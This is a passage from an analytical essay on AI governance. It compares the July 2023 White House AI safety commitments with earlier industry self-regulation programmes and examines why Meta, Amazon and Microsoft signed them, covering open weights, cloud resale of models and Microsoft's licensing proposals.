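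Like the AI pledges, Responsible Care committed companies to practices rather than results. Its six codes contained more than 100 practices, but each company set its own targets and graded its own progress. A board member of the association called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 1,500 chemical firms and their 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic releases that plants must report under federal law, weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant's releases with those expected for its size and line of business. They measured how well known each company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands.

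The 130 firms in the programme in 1990 tended to be larger and better known than the rest, and to depend more on chemicals. They also polluted more than other firms in their sectors, and worked in sectors that polluted more. King and Lenox had predicted this. A well-known company loses more when its industry has a bad reputation, and a heavy polluter benefits more from the protection that membership offers after an accident. This pattern would lead us to expect Meta and Amazon to sign, whatever their scientists thought. It explains Inflection less well, because Inflection had much less of a reputation to protect.

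Membership did not make companies improve faster. In the main comparison, members cut their emissions, measured relative to similar firms, more slowly than non-members did, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, and they warned against concluding that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it had not helped its members. After 1990, non-members' yearly improvement sped up by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2, perhaps because campaigners turned their attention to companies outside the programme.

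The study has limits as evidence about signing. Every member of the trade association had to adopt Responsible Care, so a company might have joined for the lobbying and accepted the codes as a condition of membership. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported the industry's reply that it had since replaced the old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification.

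King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which US nuclear companies supervise each other. One earlier study had judged the Institute highly successful. It had far fewer members than Responsible Care, and a federal regulator supported its work. The Institute twice passed its findings to that regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists outside pressure and impartial checks among the features of programmes that work. The group of AI companies that signed in July 2023 was also small, but it had no such regulator behind it.

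### Early and late joiners of a climate pledge

Delmas and Montes-Sancho studied Climate Challenge, the programme that Virginia Power avoided. It ran from 1995 to 2000, and utilities that joined promised the US Department of Energy that they would limit greenhouse gases. The industry hoped to avoid regulation, and the department said openly that a successful voluntary effort might make legislation unnecessary. Each utility set its own goal and could leave without penalty.

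Of the 132 large utilities in the sample, 62 signed at the opening ceremony in March 1995 after helping to negotiate the terms, 21 joined later and 49 never joined. The same pressures might lead a utility both to join and to cut emissions, so Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated how likely each utility was to join early or late, then used those estimates to explain its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity.

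Early joiners faced more political pressure. Their states' members of Congress voted more often for environmental laws, and the companies spent more on dealing with regulators. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and to be among the biggest sellers in their states, and they had already invested more in pollution control. Late joiners had invested less than either the early joiners or the companies that stayed out. They seem to have wanted to be associated with cleaner firms without the expense of controlling pollution.

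The early joiners had significantly lower emissions than the outsiders, but the late joiners and the participants as a whole did not. The size of the early joiners' advantage is less certain than its direction. In the paper's example, an average utility that joined early goes from 0.69 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour in 1996 to 0.204 in 2000, a fall of about 70 per cent, which is hard to believe in four years. The paper gives the decrease as 14.1 per cent, which fits the example only as a yearly average over five years. The analysis also compares emission levels rather than each utility's change from its own starting point, so some of the gap may have existed before the programme began.

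The two studies' findings on timing differ. King and Lenox found little difference between the founding members of Responsible Care and the firms that joined later. Late joining may therefore signal an empty promise only where the early companies helped write the terms, as in Climate Challenge.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

King and Lenox could measure pollution using ten years of compulsory reports, and they remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries. AI is one of them, because there is no agreed measure of how much danger a model adds. Anyone judging the signatories therefore has to look mainly at their policies, tests and reports, and a company can have all of these and still be careless.

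Chemical makers and utilities made promises about plants that were already running, so they could estimate what a cleaner plant would cost. The July pledges covered future models, so an AI company could only guess at its cost of compliance. That uncertainty probably made signing easier, since a company could leave later without penalty.

Belief in the danger may matter more in AI than it did in the older cases. Chemical companies could dispute how much harm their releases did, but not that the releases existed. An AI company that doubted the gravest danger would lend it credibility by signing, a drawback with no close equivalent in the pollution studies. A company that sincerely believed in the danger might accept a bad bargain that, under the rule, it would refuse.

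Also, only seven companies signed in July, far too few for this kind of statistical analysis, and the White House chose whom to invite. Utilities could join Climate Challenge for more than four years. It isn't clear which AI companies count as early signers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft resemble the utilities that negotiated the terms, while the September companies and Apple clearly came late. Meta, Amazon and Inflection fall somewhere in between, since their part in the drafting is unclear.

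### Four predictions

The theories and the older pledges still lead to expectations that the record of the AI companies could contradict.

1. Cost predicts refusal better than belief does. Doubters sign cheap texts, and each company objects first to whatever threatens its main business, such as limits on publishing weights for Meta or duties on resold models for Amazon and Microsoft. A doubter that refused a cheap pledge would count against this, as would one that accepted an expensive pledge.
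2. Companies that helped to write the pledges do more to keep them than companies that joined later. If late joiners of similar size and resources do just as well, Climate Challenge is a poor guide to AI.
3. Effort follows the threat of a law. When regulation looks less likely, companies that signed to prevent it should test and publish less, or decline to promise more. Companies that signed out of fear of the technology should carry on as before.
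4. Leading developers support binding rules that cost smaller or more open competitors more than themselves. A leader that campaigned for a rule whose burden fell mainly on its own models would be hard to explain as a company trying to raise its rivals' costs.

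## Meta: open weights and public doubt about extreme risk

Of the seven companies' signatures, Meta's is the hardest to attribute to conviction. On 18 July 2023 the company released a large language model for free. On 19 July Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, told the BBC that such models were "quite stupid", and on 21 July he went to the White House as Meta promised to guard against the dangers of advanced AI. His doubts and the promise conflict less than they appear to, because Clegg was talking about existing models, while the pledge's duties on particular models covered only more powerful future ones. The pledge also left Meta free to publish model weights, which was very important to its business.

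### From the LLaMA leak to the White House

Meta announced its first LLaMA model on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights only to researchers it approved. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta had quickly withdrawn another recent model, Galactica, after researchers found that it routinely gave people biased or inaccurate information. LLaMA was still a research project, and no Meta product used it.

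The restriction lasted a few days. According to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*, copies appeared on the message board 4chan and on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. From then on, anyone could download the model without asking Meta.

On 6 June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about its LLaMA model. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee that had heard Sam Altman of OpenAI the month before, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In their letter, included in the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), they wrote that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread and complained that the company appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk. They gave the example of a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be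 someone's son and begs for money, which ChatGPT refused to write and LLaMA wrote. They also contrasted Meta's thin documentation with what OpenAI had published about GPT-4.

The senators granted that openness helps researchers find flaws and can stop a few companies from dominating AI, but they worried that nobody can recall a model once strangers have downloaded it. They asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June, including whether it had a policy on which models were too capable to publish.

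Six weeks after the letter, Meta (2023) made access easier by announcing that Llama 2 would be free for research and commercial use, with Microsoft as its preferred partner and Amazon's cloud service among the other distributors. Researchers had requested access to the first model more than 100,000 times. Meta released much more documentation with Llama 2 than with the first model. It described the model's known shortcomings, published a developer guide and a list of forbidden uses, and reported that its own staff and outside testers had red-teamed the chat versions.

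These additions met several of the senators' complaints, but the letter may not have prompted them. The Irish Times' *Talk of AI dangers has ‘run ahead of the technology’* reports that Clegg told the BBC 350 people had spent several months stress-testing Meta's models, so much of the testing probably began before the letter arrived.

In the same interview, Clegg responded to Dame Wendy Hall, who co-chaired a British government review of AI and had compared releasing the model to handing people a template for a nuclear bomb. He called the comparison "complete hyperbole". *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually* (Taylor, 2023) gives his fuller argument. He said many warnings about threats to human existence concerned models that did not yet exist and could think for themselves and reproduce. Meta's models, he said, fell far short of that and worked like a gigantic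 auto-fill tool that guesses the next word.

Clegg very probably knew about the pledge when he said this, since officials named the seven companies to reporters the next day. He evidently saw no need to soften his views before Meta signed.

### Why a seller of advertising gives a model away

Zuckerberg explained Meta's reasons to investors in April 2023, three months before the pledge. His explanation starts with how Meta makes money. Advertising brought in $28.1 billion of the company's $28.6 billion in revenue in the first quarter of 2023, about 98 per cent, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and want to keep the software behind it to themselves. Meta did not sell cloud computing, and Zuckerberg told investors that it was "playing a different game".

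In a hypothetical example, two companies each spend $1 billion a year running their models, and each would save 10 per cent if it published the weights and outsiders found cheaper ways to run them. One company also earns $2 billion a year by selling access to its model and would lose half of that if customers could download the model for free, so publishing would cost it $900 million a year on balance. The other sells only advertising, so publishing would save it $100 million a year.

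Meta wanted some money from Llama 2, but only from the biggest users. MBI Deep Dives' *Meta 2Q'23 Earnings Update* explains that companies with more than 700 million users had to make a separate arrangement with Meta, and quotes Zuckerberg as wanting "some portion of the revenue" when Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold the model. The sums were small, and Investment Wiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2023 Q2*, a summary of the July call, reports that Meta's finance chief did not expect Llama to become a separate line of business revenue. Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* reports that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, said Llama 2 was not open source because Meta's licence restricted its use.

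Meta had few model sales to lose, so giving Llama away cost it little. It gained in several ways, one of which involves what economists call a complement, a product that raises demand for something else a company sells when its price falls, as cheap printers raise demand for ink. Zuckerberg pointed out in April that most small businesses can't pay staff to chat with customers all day. If AI models could do this cheaply, tens of millions of those businesses might use Meta's messaging apps, where it sells advertisements and paid messages. AI could also help advertisers make pictures for their campaigns.

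Meta could have had some of these benefits by keeping the model private and building everything itself, but publishing it adds the work of outsiders. For example, a software firm might build a customer-service assistant on Llama and connect it to WhatsApp, which would increase WhatsApp's use without Meta paying for the assistant. But the same firm might connect it to a competitor's app, and competing social networks below the licence's size limit could also use Llama for free. The complement argument therefore depends on Meta capturing a good share of the new activity. With more than three billion people using its apps, Meta had the scale to do that.

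Outsiders can also improve the model itself. Meta had already seen this with the Open Compute Project, where it shared designs for its computing infrastructure and its costs fell because other companies used them. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), five days after the pledge, Zuckerberg said he hoped for similar savings from Llama 2. Meta then expected to spend $27 billion to $30 billion that year on capital projects such as data centres and servers, so even a modest saving on the AI portion would have been worthwhile.

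If enough developers build on Llama, they create tools and techniques that Meta can use straight away. Meta had already published PyTorch, which became a leading toolkit for building AI systems, and React, a similar toolkit for websites and apps. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), Zuckerberg said that becoming an industry standard helps Meta improve its products faster, and that open systems help with hiring because researchers like to work on them. He also argued that other open models would exist anyway, so keeping Llama private would not deprive competitors of much.

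Setting the standard also protects Meta from having to follow another company's. In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg named Apple's "constrained" platform as a major reason for his interest in open AI. Meta reaches many of its users through iPhones, and in April 2023 its executives were still telling investors how they were coping with Apple's changes to advertising on those phones. Meta could face the same problem again if a rival's closed model became as necessary as the phone. Zuckerberg argued that Llama had to be open "generation after generation" to become the standard.

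Meta had probably not worked all this out by the time it signed. Stratechery, a newsletter on technology and business, wrote after the April call that the company sensed an opportunity in open source but did not yet know how to exploit it. Zuckerberg did not give his fullest list of benefits until February 2024, but Meta had already made the core of the argument in April. By that argument, a duty to test models before release would have delayed Llama by some weeks or months, while a ban on publishing the weights would have ended the outside improvements and any hope of setting the standard.

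### Whether a sceptic can sign

To convict Meta of hypocrisy, or at least of contradicting itself, a critic needs three claims:

1. The July commitments presuppose that frontier models could be extremely dangerous.
2. A company that signs is declaring that it believes this.
3. Meta denied it.

The claim about what the commitments presuppose is partly true, since they grew out of concern about future models. But no company had to say how likely a catastrophe was, and a company can reasonably promise to look for a danger if it can't rule that danger out in advance. If a company puts the chance of a disaster at one in ten thousand and expects the disaster to cost it $10 billion, a test that would reliably prevent it is worth up to $1 million.

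Meta's conduct fits this reading. It later told the British government that it had tested whether Llama 2 could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that it had dealt with the findings, which were "marginal". So Meta had checked for the kind of danger that Clegg was ridiculing in public. These positions are consistent, because finding little risk in a test is a reasonable basis for dismissing a comparison with a nuclear bomb. However, the results come only from Meta, which summarised them in half a sentence.

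The July commitments are promises to act, so a company could sign them honestly without believing that AI poses an extreme risk. A factory owner who thinks a fire unlikely can likewise agree in good faith to install extinguishers. Treating a signature as a declaration of belief confuses the commitments with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which consisted of a single opinion that every signer endorsed.

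Meta still expressed some belief in future risks. Clegg called the commitments an important first step, and in October the company wrote that they struck a reasonable balance between "today's concerns and the potential risks of the future". Meta could hardly have written that sincerely if it thought future risks were pure fantasy. But the October statement commits it only to the view that advanced AI might bring risks that deserve some precautions, which is well short of endorsing the frontier-risk framing.

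Clegg did not dismiss frontier risk when he denied on 19 July that current models were dangerous in the way people feared. He did not argue that an AI able to think for itself and reproduce would be harmless. Similarly, in its Llama 2 announcement, Meta several times defended openness for "today's" AI models but did not promise to publish every later one.

Clegg's remarks and the pledge don't cover quite the same systems. He spoke about the models of 2023 and about superintelligent machines, while the July pledge covers models starting just above GPT-4. A successor to Llama could surpass GPT-4 and fall under the pledge, yet still be an auto-fill tool by his standards. He didn't tell the BBC how dangerous such a model might be. His words are therefore compatible with the pledge, but that does not mean he shared the worry behind it.

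By the autumn Clegg sounded more dismissive. Before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November, he compared fears of AI to past moral panics over video games, radio and the bicycle, and said people were competing to imagine the most outlandish dangers (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to*). Those comparisons suggest that the fears are silly, which is a stronger claim than that they are premature. Two months later, Clegg's *On AI, Progress and Vigilance Can Go Hand in Hand* returned to the milder view that people should prepare for future risks without neglecting present ones. His statements do not give a single Meta position on extreme risk.

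### LeCun's stronger denial

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears of an AI takeover for future systems as well as existing ones. At a Meta event in Paris in June 2023, he told the BBC that AI would undoubtedly surpass human intelligence, though not for years or even decades. Even then, he said, the idea of its escaping human control was "preposterously ridiculous", as Digital Trends reported. He thought people who feared a takeover were projecting human nature onto machines. Belshaw's *AI, domination, and moral character* summarises a later Financial Times interview in which he said that intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate others. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he likened the fears to those of an "apocalyptic cult".

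LeCun thus rejects the most extreme part of the frontier-risk framing, that machines could evade human control, for both present and future models. His position doesn't address the danger that a person might use a capable model to make a weapon or break into a computer, and most of what the July commitments ask testers to look for is misuse of this kind. The list also includes self-replication, but LeCun would presumably expect that test to find nothing worth fearing. A company can still run it, at modest cost, to reassure people who disagree with him.

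One of LeCun's arguments supports testing. 21st Century Chronicle quotes him as saying that "if you realise it's not safe you just don't build it", but someone has to check a system to realise that. His real disagreement with the scientists who feared AI is about whether developers will notice the danger in time. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that they might not. LeCun seems to have expected engineers to see a problem early enough to fix it or stop.

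His argument is weakest when applied to open weights, the most distinctive part of Meta's strategy. Meta can't recall weights that people have copied, so it has to find any danger before release. A company that trusts engineers to stop in time and also publishes its weights therefore needs more testing before release than its competitors do.

Clegg, not LeCun, also spoke for Meta when it made the promise. LeCun told TIME that staying silent wasn't his style, and he has remained outspoken since leaving the company. *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reported in May that he had attacked executives who predict mass unemployment from AI. Unemployment is a different warning from extinction, but his criticism suggests that his impatience with alarm was his own and not something Meta had told him to express. His opinions are good evidence that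 Meta had prominent doubters, but they don't help much to explain how the company decided to sign.

### Meta's stated reason and the other candidates

Meta gave its fullest explanation in October 2023, in the *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) it submitted to the summit at Bletchley Park. The company wrote that it had joined because the commitments represented an "emerging industry-wide consensus" around things it had built into its products for years. It repeated the sentence under four headings, which suggests that a policy department drafted it carefully, and we learn little from it about what executives discussed in July.

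Observers can find several other motives, and the documents support them unevenly.

| Possible motive | What documents show | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ordinary safety duties | Meta gave this reason, and it had red-teamed and documented Llama 2 before signing | That agreement decided the matter |
| Avoiding absence | Officials left Meta out in May, and two senators criticised it in June | That either event affected the decision |
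| Protecting open release | The text allows Meta to publish weights, and Meta kept defending the practice | That Meta asked for the wording or would have refused a stricter text |
| Influence on the executive order | Officials had said that an order was coming, and Clegg wanted other governments to copy the pledge | That Meta signed in order to shape the order |

Meta was under pressure that summer. Besides the White House's snub and the senators' letter, an Irish regulator had fined it €1.2 billion in May for sending European users' data to the United States. A refusal to sign would have come three days after the release of Llama 2, when critics were already accusing the company of recklessness. In *Mark Zuckerberg Is Coming for Sam Altman and OpenAI*, the columnist Kantrowitz guessed that the exclusion in May "must've stung" and noted how quickly Meta brought out competing products afterwards.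 Whatever Zuckerberg felt, signing offered Meta a place beside the four companies from the May meeting.

The pressure had limited effect. The senators had complained about loose access to the first LLaMA, but Meta, whether or not in response, stopped vetting researchers and let almost anyone have the second. It was willing to add tests and paperwork but not to stop publishing its models' weights. This fits the rule in the previous section for a company that had a lot to lose by not signing and one practice it especially wanted to keep.

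The senators reminded Zuckerberg that Meta was already under a consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission, a settlement that the agency can enforce. That history gave Meta more to gain than most companies from looking cooperative. It also gave Meta more reason to fear making a promise it might break, and so to prefer loose wording.

Meta's October submission shows how the company understood the pledge in relation to open release. Meta repeated the pledge's security promises for unreleased frontier models almost word for word, with the aim of preventing an "unapproved release". In the same document, it praised open release for letting thousands of contributors find risks. Meta evidently saw no conflict between publishing weights and protecting them until it chose to do so.

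It is not known whether Meta secured this freedom in the negotiations. It had the most obvious interest in it, but Microsoft and Amazon were about to distribute Llama 2 and had no reason to want a ban on open weights either. It seems more likely that Meta found nothing in the text that it had to refuse.

Meta was also not committed to publishing everything. The submission accepts that some models are unsuitable for open licences. In City AM's *Meta president Nick Clegg says AI can’t be kept in the ‘clammy*, Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice-president of AI research, said the company had withheld a speech generator because people could too easily misuse it. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that by July 2025 Zuckerberg was writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Meta wanted to decide for itself which models to release openly,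 and the July 2023 pledges allowed it to.

The executive order is the hardest motive to assess. The day before the announcement, an official stressed to reporters that an order was on its way, according to FedScoop, so Meta knew that further rules were coming. Clegg hoped that other governments would follow the pledge, which suggests that he preferred rules of this kind to stricter ones. His later statements suggest the same. He warned against premature regulation in the week that President Biden signed the order, and in 2024 he called it "crude" to demand more disclosure from a model just because it was large.

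None of this shows that he expected a signature to bring influence. Guests at the White House usually praise the government's initiatives, and a company of Meta's size could have lobbied over the order without signing anything. The theory of raising rivals' costs suggests one more reason for Meta to want to be present. Hogg reported that Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, suspected many large companies would find it convenient not to have to compete with open models. If Meta's executives shared that suspicion, they would not have wanted the companies with closed models to be the only ones advising the White House, though no document shows them saying so in July 2023.

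The written record best supports the explanation that Meta signed because it agreed with the pledge's ordinary duties. By 18 July Meta had hired outsiders to attack Llama 2, described the model's weaknesses and endorsed an industry framework for AI-made images and sound. These steps closely match several of the commitments, and Meta took them before anyone could hold it to the pledge. They cover harms that Clegg and LeCun took seriously, such as fraud, hate speech and bad medical advice.

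There is some reason to doubt the words "for years", though. Only five months earlier, Meta had released the first LLaMA with so little documentation that two senators complained. The company could answer that LLaMA was a research model and that its claim was about products. That is accurate, but open weights blur the distinction, because outsiders can turn a research model into a product within days.

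The submission also shows that Meta's agreement with ordinary safety practice was weak on monitoring for misuse after release. Under that heading, Meta wrote only "See response above", referring to a list of web pages and an email address for reporting problems with Llama 2, along with feedback buttons in its own apps. A company that runs its model on its own servers can look for suspicious requests. Meta could do this in its apps, but for copies of Llama on other people's computers it had to rely on people reporting problems.

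## Amazon and Microsoft: cloud companies selling other firms' models

Meta gave Llama 2 away, but businesses still needed powerful computers to run it, which Amazon and Microsoft rented out. The two companies also sold access to models whose developers kept the weights private. In July 2023, the best-known models they offered were made by other firms.

Amazon and Microsoft signed the same text but followed it up very differently. Microsoft published fourteen promises of its own, including support for a law requiring developers of the most capable models to obtain a licence. Amazon published a page that restated the eight commitments and described its own products.

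### How the business works

A cloud company charges other businesses to use the computers in its data centres. To sell access to a model, it runs the model on those computers and lets customers' software send requests to it through an application programming interface (API). A bank's software, for example, might send a client's question to the model and get a draft answer back. The bank never holds the model's weights, and the cloud company earns money from the model's use regardless of who built it.

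In April 2023 Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said that most of the money spent on foundation models was going into training them. It expected spending to shift towards running them, because a developer trains a model only occasionally, while a busy application may use it millions of times an hour. A cloud company can therefore profit from AI without owning the best model.

A cloud company that sells other firms' models needs its customers' trust. AWS reported that customers wanted to adapt models with their own data while keeping that data private and under their control. It gave the example of a financial firm that would train a model on past internal reports so that the model could write the daily one. If those reports leaked, or the model produced nonsense, the firm might blame the cloud company as much as the model's developer. The July commitments on security, finding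 flaws and public reporting address these worries. Amazon and Microsoft therefore had a commercial reason to want a reputation for care, and because they already ran large security operations, the pledge probably added little to their costs.

Governments were also customers. AWS said government agencies used its AI tools, and a company that sells to the government has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with the White House. This motive for signing is plausible, but there is no direct evidence for it, and neither company linked its signature to its government sales in its July statements.

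### Amazon's range of models

AWS announced Bedrock in April 2023 as a service offering models from AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Stability AI and Amazon. A customer that wanted advertising text in its own style could supply as few as 20 examples. Bedrock would train a private copy of the model on them, without using the customer's data to improve the original model.

Amazon called its own models Titan and started with two. One wrote and summarised text. The other turned text into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so that a search for "warm coat" can also find a parka. AWS said it had built Titan to remove harmful material from data, refuse inappropriate requests and filter its answers.

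In April, AWS was letting only a few customers try Titan. The White House nevertheless listed it in July, beside GPT-4, as an example of the industry frontier, though few outsiders could have checked whether it belonged there. Amazon's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its submission to the British summit that autumn, still described Titan Text as a limited preview for selected customers.

Amazon put more effort into widening its choice of models. Constellation Research's *AWS launches generative AI tools for developers* (2023) reports that AWS introduced new models five days after the pledge, within hours of Microsoft and Google executives telling investors that generative AI was driving demand for their clouds. By the autumn, Bedrock also offered models from Cohere and Meta. Of the five outside developers whose models it offered, Anthropic and Meta had made the White House commitments in July,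 Cohere and Stability AI had made them in September, and AI21 Labs had not made them.

Amazon was therefore selling both Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. Anthropic's founders had publicly ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war, while Meta's chief AI scientist found fears of an AI takeover ridiculous. A company selling both models had little to gain by taking sides on AI risk. That describes Amazon's commercial position, but Amazon has never given it as a reason for anything it did.

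The British submission also shows how Amazon divided the safety work. Amazon described tests of Titan during development, before release and afterwards, some by outside specialists. For Bedrock as a whole, it described automatic checks on customers' prompts and the models' answers. It might pass anonymous totals from those checks to the outside developers, and it could suspend customers who broke its rules or the developer's. It did not describe any tests of its own for dangerous capabilities in Claude or Llama 2.

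### Amazon's statement of 21 July

Amazon announced that it had joined President Biden and others in a commitment "to continue promoting" safe AI. It said the commitments apply to future models "overall more powerful than any currently released foundation models". Whoever drafted this must have known that it excluded every version of Amazon's Titan models that customers already had.

Amazon then lists the eight commitments in wording close to the White House's. It gives something like a reason for signing only after the list, where it calls the commitments "forward-looking" and "aligned with Amazon's approach" to AI development. "Forward-looking" accurately describes the scope clause, and the description suited Amazon because the company sold nothing that the clause covered.

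Most of the remaining text concerns products. CodeWhisperer suggests code to programmers and scans it for security flaws, and SageMaker Clarify measures bias in a model's predictions. AI Service Cards, which Amazon introduced in 2022, describe each service's intended uses and limits for customers. These are reasonable evidence that Amazon took everyday safety seriously before anyone asked it to, but they give almost no indication of how it would examine a model that might help someone make a weapon.

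Amazon did not mention Bedrock or any model from another company in the statement, although it was promoting those models that month. A week later, Amazon wrote that the pledge was consistent with how it developed "our own generative AI services", and again discussed only Titan and CodeWhisperer. Neither the July text nor Amazon's statements specified whether a reseller has duties of its own.

Amazon's later remarks add little. In September it called the commitments a continuation of existing work. Some time after President Biden's executive order of October 2023, it praised them as "forward-looking, flexible, and durable best practices" and said it supported risk-based regulation that still allowed innovation. On the first anniversary of the pledge, Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, called for countries to align their rules on responsible AI to protect American prosperity and security,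 according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Calls for Development of Global Rules for Responsible AI*. The word "flexible" may hint at a preference for voluntary pledges over stricter law, but one adjective in a press release is weak evidence.

In these statements, Amazon's only explanation for signing is that it was already doing what it promised. That may be the whole explanation, but Amazon could have written the same statements if it had signed to please officials or to avoid being the only large cloud company that didn't sign. No executive describes how the company made the decision.

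In its British submission, Amazon assessed Titan's risk by asking whether the model made harm more likely or more severe than internet access alone would. In a hypothetical case where 10 in 1,000 would-be attackers succeed with a search engine, Titan adds no risk if 10 in 1,000 succeed with it, but raises the risk by half if 15 do. Amazon reported that Titan added no risk, which is unsurprising for a model of modest ability.

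The British government had also asked when Amazon would consider it unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model. Amazon named no conditions. It answered that researchers first had to agree on what a capability is and how capabilities relate to risk, and added that "capability does not necessarily correlate with risk". The remark fits poorly with the scope clause's test of overall power. But Amazon's doubt is about measurement, and someone who shared it could still worry a great deal about future models.

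### The Anthropic investment

On 25 September 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. McKay's *Amazon Announces Strategic Collaboration with Anthropic* gives the first payment as $1.25 billion. Investors had valued Anthropic at nearly $5 billion in May, and Google had already invested $300 million and held an estimated 10 per cent, Fortune (2023) reported. Anthropic agreed to make AWS its main cloud provider, to train future models on Amazon's chips and to offer those models through Bedrock. Anthropic would presumably return some of Amazon's money as payment for computing.

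The deal gave Amazon a direct interest in a company likely to build models that the July commitments covered. None of the accounts of the deal gives dates for the investment talks, so it is unclear whether Amazon had Anthropic in mind when it signed in July. The two companies already did business by then, since Anthropic had used AWS since 2021 and Claude had been on Bedrock's list from the start. But Anthropic wrote that the two companies had "independently supported" the commitments.

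Anthropic also reported that Amazon had committed, as part of their commercial agreement, to promoting and implementing good safety practice on Bedrock. A supplier had thus obtained a promise about resold models that the White House text had not clearly required.

### Microsoft's fourteen promises

Microsoft's position in 2023 was simpler, because its most important models came from one partner, OpenAI. Microsoft was both a major investor in OpenAI and its cloud provider. Its submission to the British summit (Microsoft, 2023) described a collaboration dating from 2019, in which OpenAI developed new frontier models on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers, and Microsoft sold the models to businesses and built them into products such as Bing. The submission did not give the size of Microsoft's stake or how much it had invested.

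Microsoft's *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, published on the day of the pledge, endorsed all eight White House commitments and announced additional ones. The accompanying document, dated 19 July, contains fourteen promises, some of which cover the same ground as the White House text in more detail.

| Relation to the White House text | Microsoft's promises |
|---|---|
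| Expands on a subject already there | Red-teaming; a forum for evaluation standards; marking AI-made images; cybersecurity; exchanging information on threats; explaining systems' limits to users |
| Adds work for Microsoft | Following a federal risk framework; safety plans and "safety brakes"; access for academic researchers; help with a national research resource; a yearly transparency report |
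| Supports new public rules | Licensing; know-your-customer checks; a national registry of high-risk systems |

Several of the promises that add work are easy to check. Microsoft promised to follow the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, and to confirm this in its customer contracts, where customers can look for the clause. The safety brakes would apply where a highly capable model controlled something like a power grid, and would let the system detect unintended behaviour and shut itself off.

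Know-your-customer checks come from banking, where the law requires firms to verify their clients' identities, judge how risky each client is and watch for suspicious payments. Microsoft wanted similar duties for sensitive uses of powerful AI. The registry would be a public website listing high-risk AI systems and the measures taken to make them safe. Microsoft pointed to Amsterdam's register of algorithms as a model.

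Microsoft promised only to "support the development" of a scheme for licensing, know-your-customer rules and the registry. That required almost nothing of the company until a government acted. It did create a real but distant risk of embarrassment if Microsoft later fought the law it had asked for.

Microsoft also had the staff to keep the promises that took effect sooner. *Governing AI* (Smith, 2023), the company's policy blueprint of 25 May, reports nearly 350 employees working on responsible AI and about 600 reviews of sensitive uses since 2019. A transparency report adds only modest work for a company with that many people already on the subject.

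### Who tests an OpenAI model on Azure

Taken alone, Microsoft's promise to refer Azure customers to OpenAI's red-teaming results sounds as if the company planned to sell GPT-4 without looking at it. The October submission describes a longer chain:

1. OpenAI trains the model and red-teams it.
2. If the model passes capability thresholds that the companies have agreed on, a joint Deployment Safety Board reviews it before release. The companies set up the board's procedures in 2021, and GPT-4 went through them.
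3. Microsoft tests each of its own products that uses the model, and can add protections there.
4. A customer who builds something on Azure receives documentation, content filters and monitoring for abuse, and designs the finished product.

Bing's chatbot went through the first three steps. Microsoft and OpenAI red-teamed the model together, and then a Microsoft team attacked the product over several rounds before a limited release. Microsoft added links to sources so people would rely less on the chatbot's answers alone, and capped the length of conversations to stop them from drifting. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* reports a similar sequence for images, in which the company's red team built on OpenAI's tests of DALL-E 3 and then tested Bing Image Creator.

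A good argument for dividing the work this way is that OpenAI knows how it trained the model, while the company building a product knows who will use it. A model that gives acceptable general answers about medicines may still be dangerous in an app that calculates children's doses, and OpenAI can't test every such app.

The weakness is in what customers are told. Microsoft wrote that when it supplies a model without designing the whole system, it relies on documentation to help customers use the model responsibly. Its July promise covers only the red-teaming results "that OpenAI makes available". If OpenAI published less, Microsoft could pass on less and still keep its promise. The Deployment Safety Board gave Microsoft information about the model that its customers didn't have, but the July document does not mention the board or promise to share its findings.

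Microsoft also turned on its content filter by default for Llama 2 models hosted on its platform, but the filter protects only people who use Llama 2 through Microsoft.

### Two readings of Microsoft's support for licensing

Microsoft proposed licences for developers of models above some threshold of capability or computing power, and for operators of the data centres. Developers would have to notify a regulator before large training runs, assess the risks and arrange tests by internal and external experts. Data centre operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, and might also have to report customers whose use of computing looked like a large training run.

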